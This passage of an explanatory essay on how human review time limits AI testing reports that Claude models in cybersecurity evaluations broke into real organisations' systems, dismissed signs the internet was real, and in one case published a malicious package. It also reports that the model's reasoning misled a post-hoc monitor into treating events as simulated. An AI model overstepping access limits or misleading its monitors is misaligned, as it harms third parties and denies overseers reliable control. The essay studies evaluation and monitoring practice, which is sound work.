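Suppose four people each read for six hours a day over five working days. That gives them 120 hours, enough to read 2,400 answers at three minutes each, or 12% of the invented test. At the pace of the customer-service reviewers, they could read only 200 to 300 conversations. They could read the judge's 216 flagged pieces of advice on the first day, but they would have little time to investigate what they found. If they also had to write the rubric and check the judge that week, they would read much less.

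Preparing a test can also depend on things that more staff or computers can't supply quickly. EquiStamp, a testing company, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test based on serious software flaws that nobody had published. EquiStamp said it would have to compete with governments to buy these flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

Testers could gain time by starting earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models while companies are still training them, because a misaligned model could already cause harm inside the company. This would give testers more weeks, but also more versions of the model to examine. Pilditch and colleagues argue that reviewers' time can't grow in proportion to the number of transcripts and new models.

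### Anthropic's delayed discoveries

A test can finish long before anyone learns what happened in it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In three incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems.

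The earliest of these incidents happened in April 2026, and Anthropic found all three on 24 July. OpenAI had announced on 21 July that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing 141,006 old test runs on 23 July. Anthropic then contacted the affected organisations, and the two it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

Nobody examined the records of the first incidents for about three months or more, although the search that found the incidents took about a day. Anthropic says that monitoring the logs in real time, or reviewing transcripts and network records more thoroughly, could have revealed the problem sooner. A scanner can check these records after every run, if someone has thought to make it look for internet access and reads its alerts.

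The fast search also missed a batch of relevant transcripts. Anthropic had relied on AI agents to find them because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering records for METR's investigation. The missing batch contained a fourth incident, which had happened at least six months earlier, in January. Anthropic made it public on 9 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

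Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. People would have needed 460,000 hours to read those at three minutes each. Three minutes would have been far too short for some, since the runs in the four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It could still have missed a transcript that showed no sign of internet access or one that Claude misread.

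Working out why the models had acted this way took longer than finding the transcripts. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September, its researchers had read the models' reasoning more closely and rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. They concluded that the models had been reckless and had dismissed signs that the internet was real. Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

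METR's agreement with Anthropic provides for an eight-week initial investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR expects a full investigation of an incident like OpenAI's to take weeks or months. Investigators need time to interview staff, try to reproduce the behaviour and look for its causes in the training data. METR also suggests narrower first investigations, which could establish the basic facts sooner.

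### Whether better models will remove the limit

Better models will probably take over much of the reading. No team of people could have reviewed Anthropic's 9.2 million transcripts in a few weeks. Better judges also reduce the number of human ratings needed to estimate an average, from 200 to 65 in one of Kim's examples. But the tester first needs human ratings to measure how good the judge is, and if the tester overrates the judge based on a pilot study, the main study will have too few human ratings.

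The models under test also improve, which can make their answers harder to judge. When Badshah and colleagues allowed a 20% error rate on one set of difficult questions, their best judge accepted 86% of verdicts on a small model's answers but only 53% on a larger model's.

A persuasive model can also mislead the model that checks it. Anthropic tested several monitors on the three incidents it had disclosed in July. Its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But monitors that read the models' reasoning after the run would have missed the most worrying case, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic could discover this failure because its staff already knew what had happened.

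Even a very good judge can be hard to verify when errors are rare. Suppose a new judge catches 99% of serious errors and wrongly flags only 0.1% of other answers. It would flag about 40 of the company's 20,000 answers, which people could read in two hours. To show with 95% confidence that the judge misses no more than 1% of serious errors, the company would need to test it on about 300 known ones, and the judge would have to catch them all. People would have to find those errors without the judge's help, because otherwise the sample would leave out the ones it misses. Since one answer in 1,000 has a serious error, people would have to read about 300,000 randomly chosen answers to find 300 errors, which would take about 15,000 hours.

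The company could plant errors instead. If a housing lawyer needed 20 minutes to write each dangerous answer, 300 answers would take 100 hours, and the company could reuse the set to test later judges. This is a much better use of the lawyer's time than reading answers at random, but it only measures how well the judge catches errors that a lawyer thought of. A new version of the assistant may make different errors, so people would still have to read some of its real answers.
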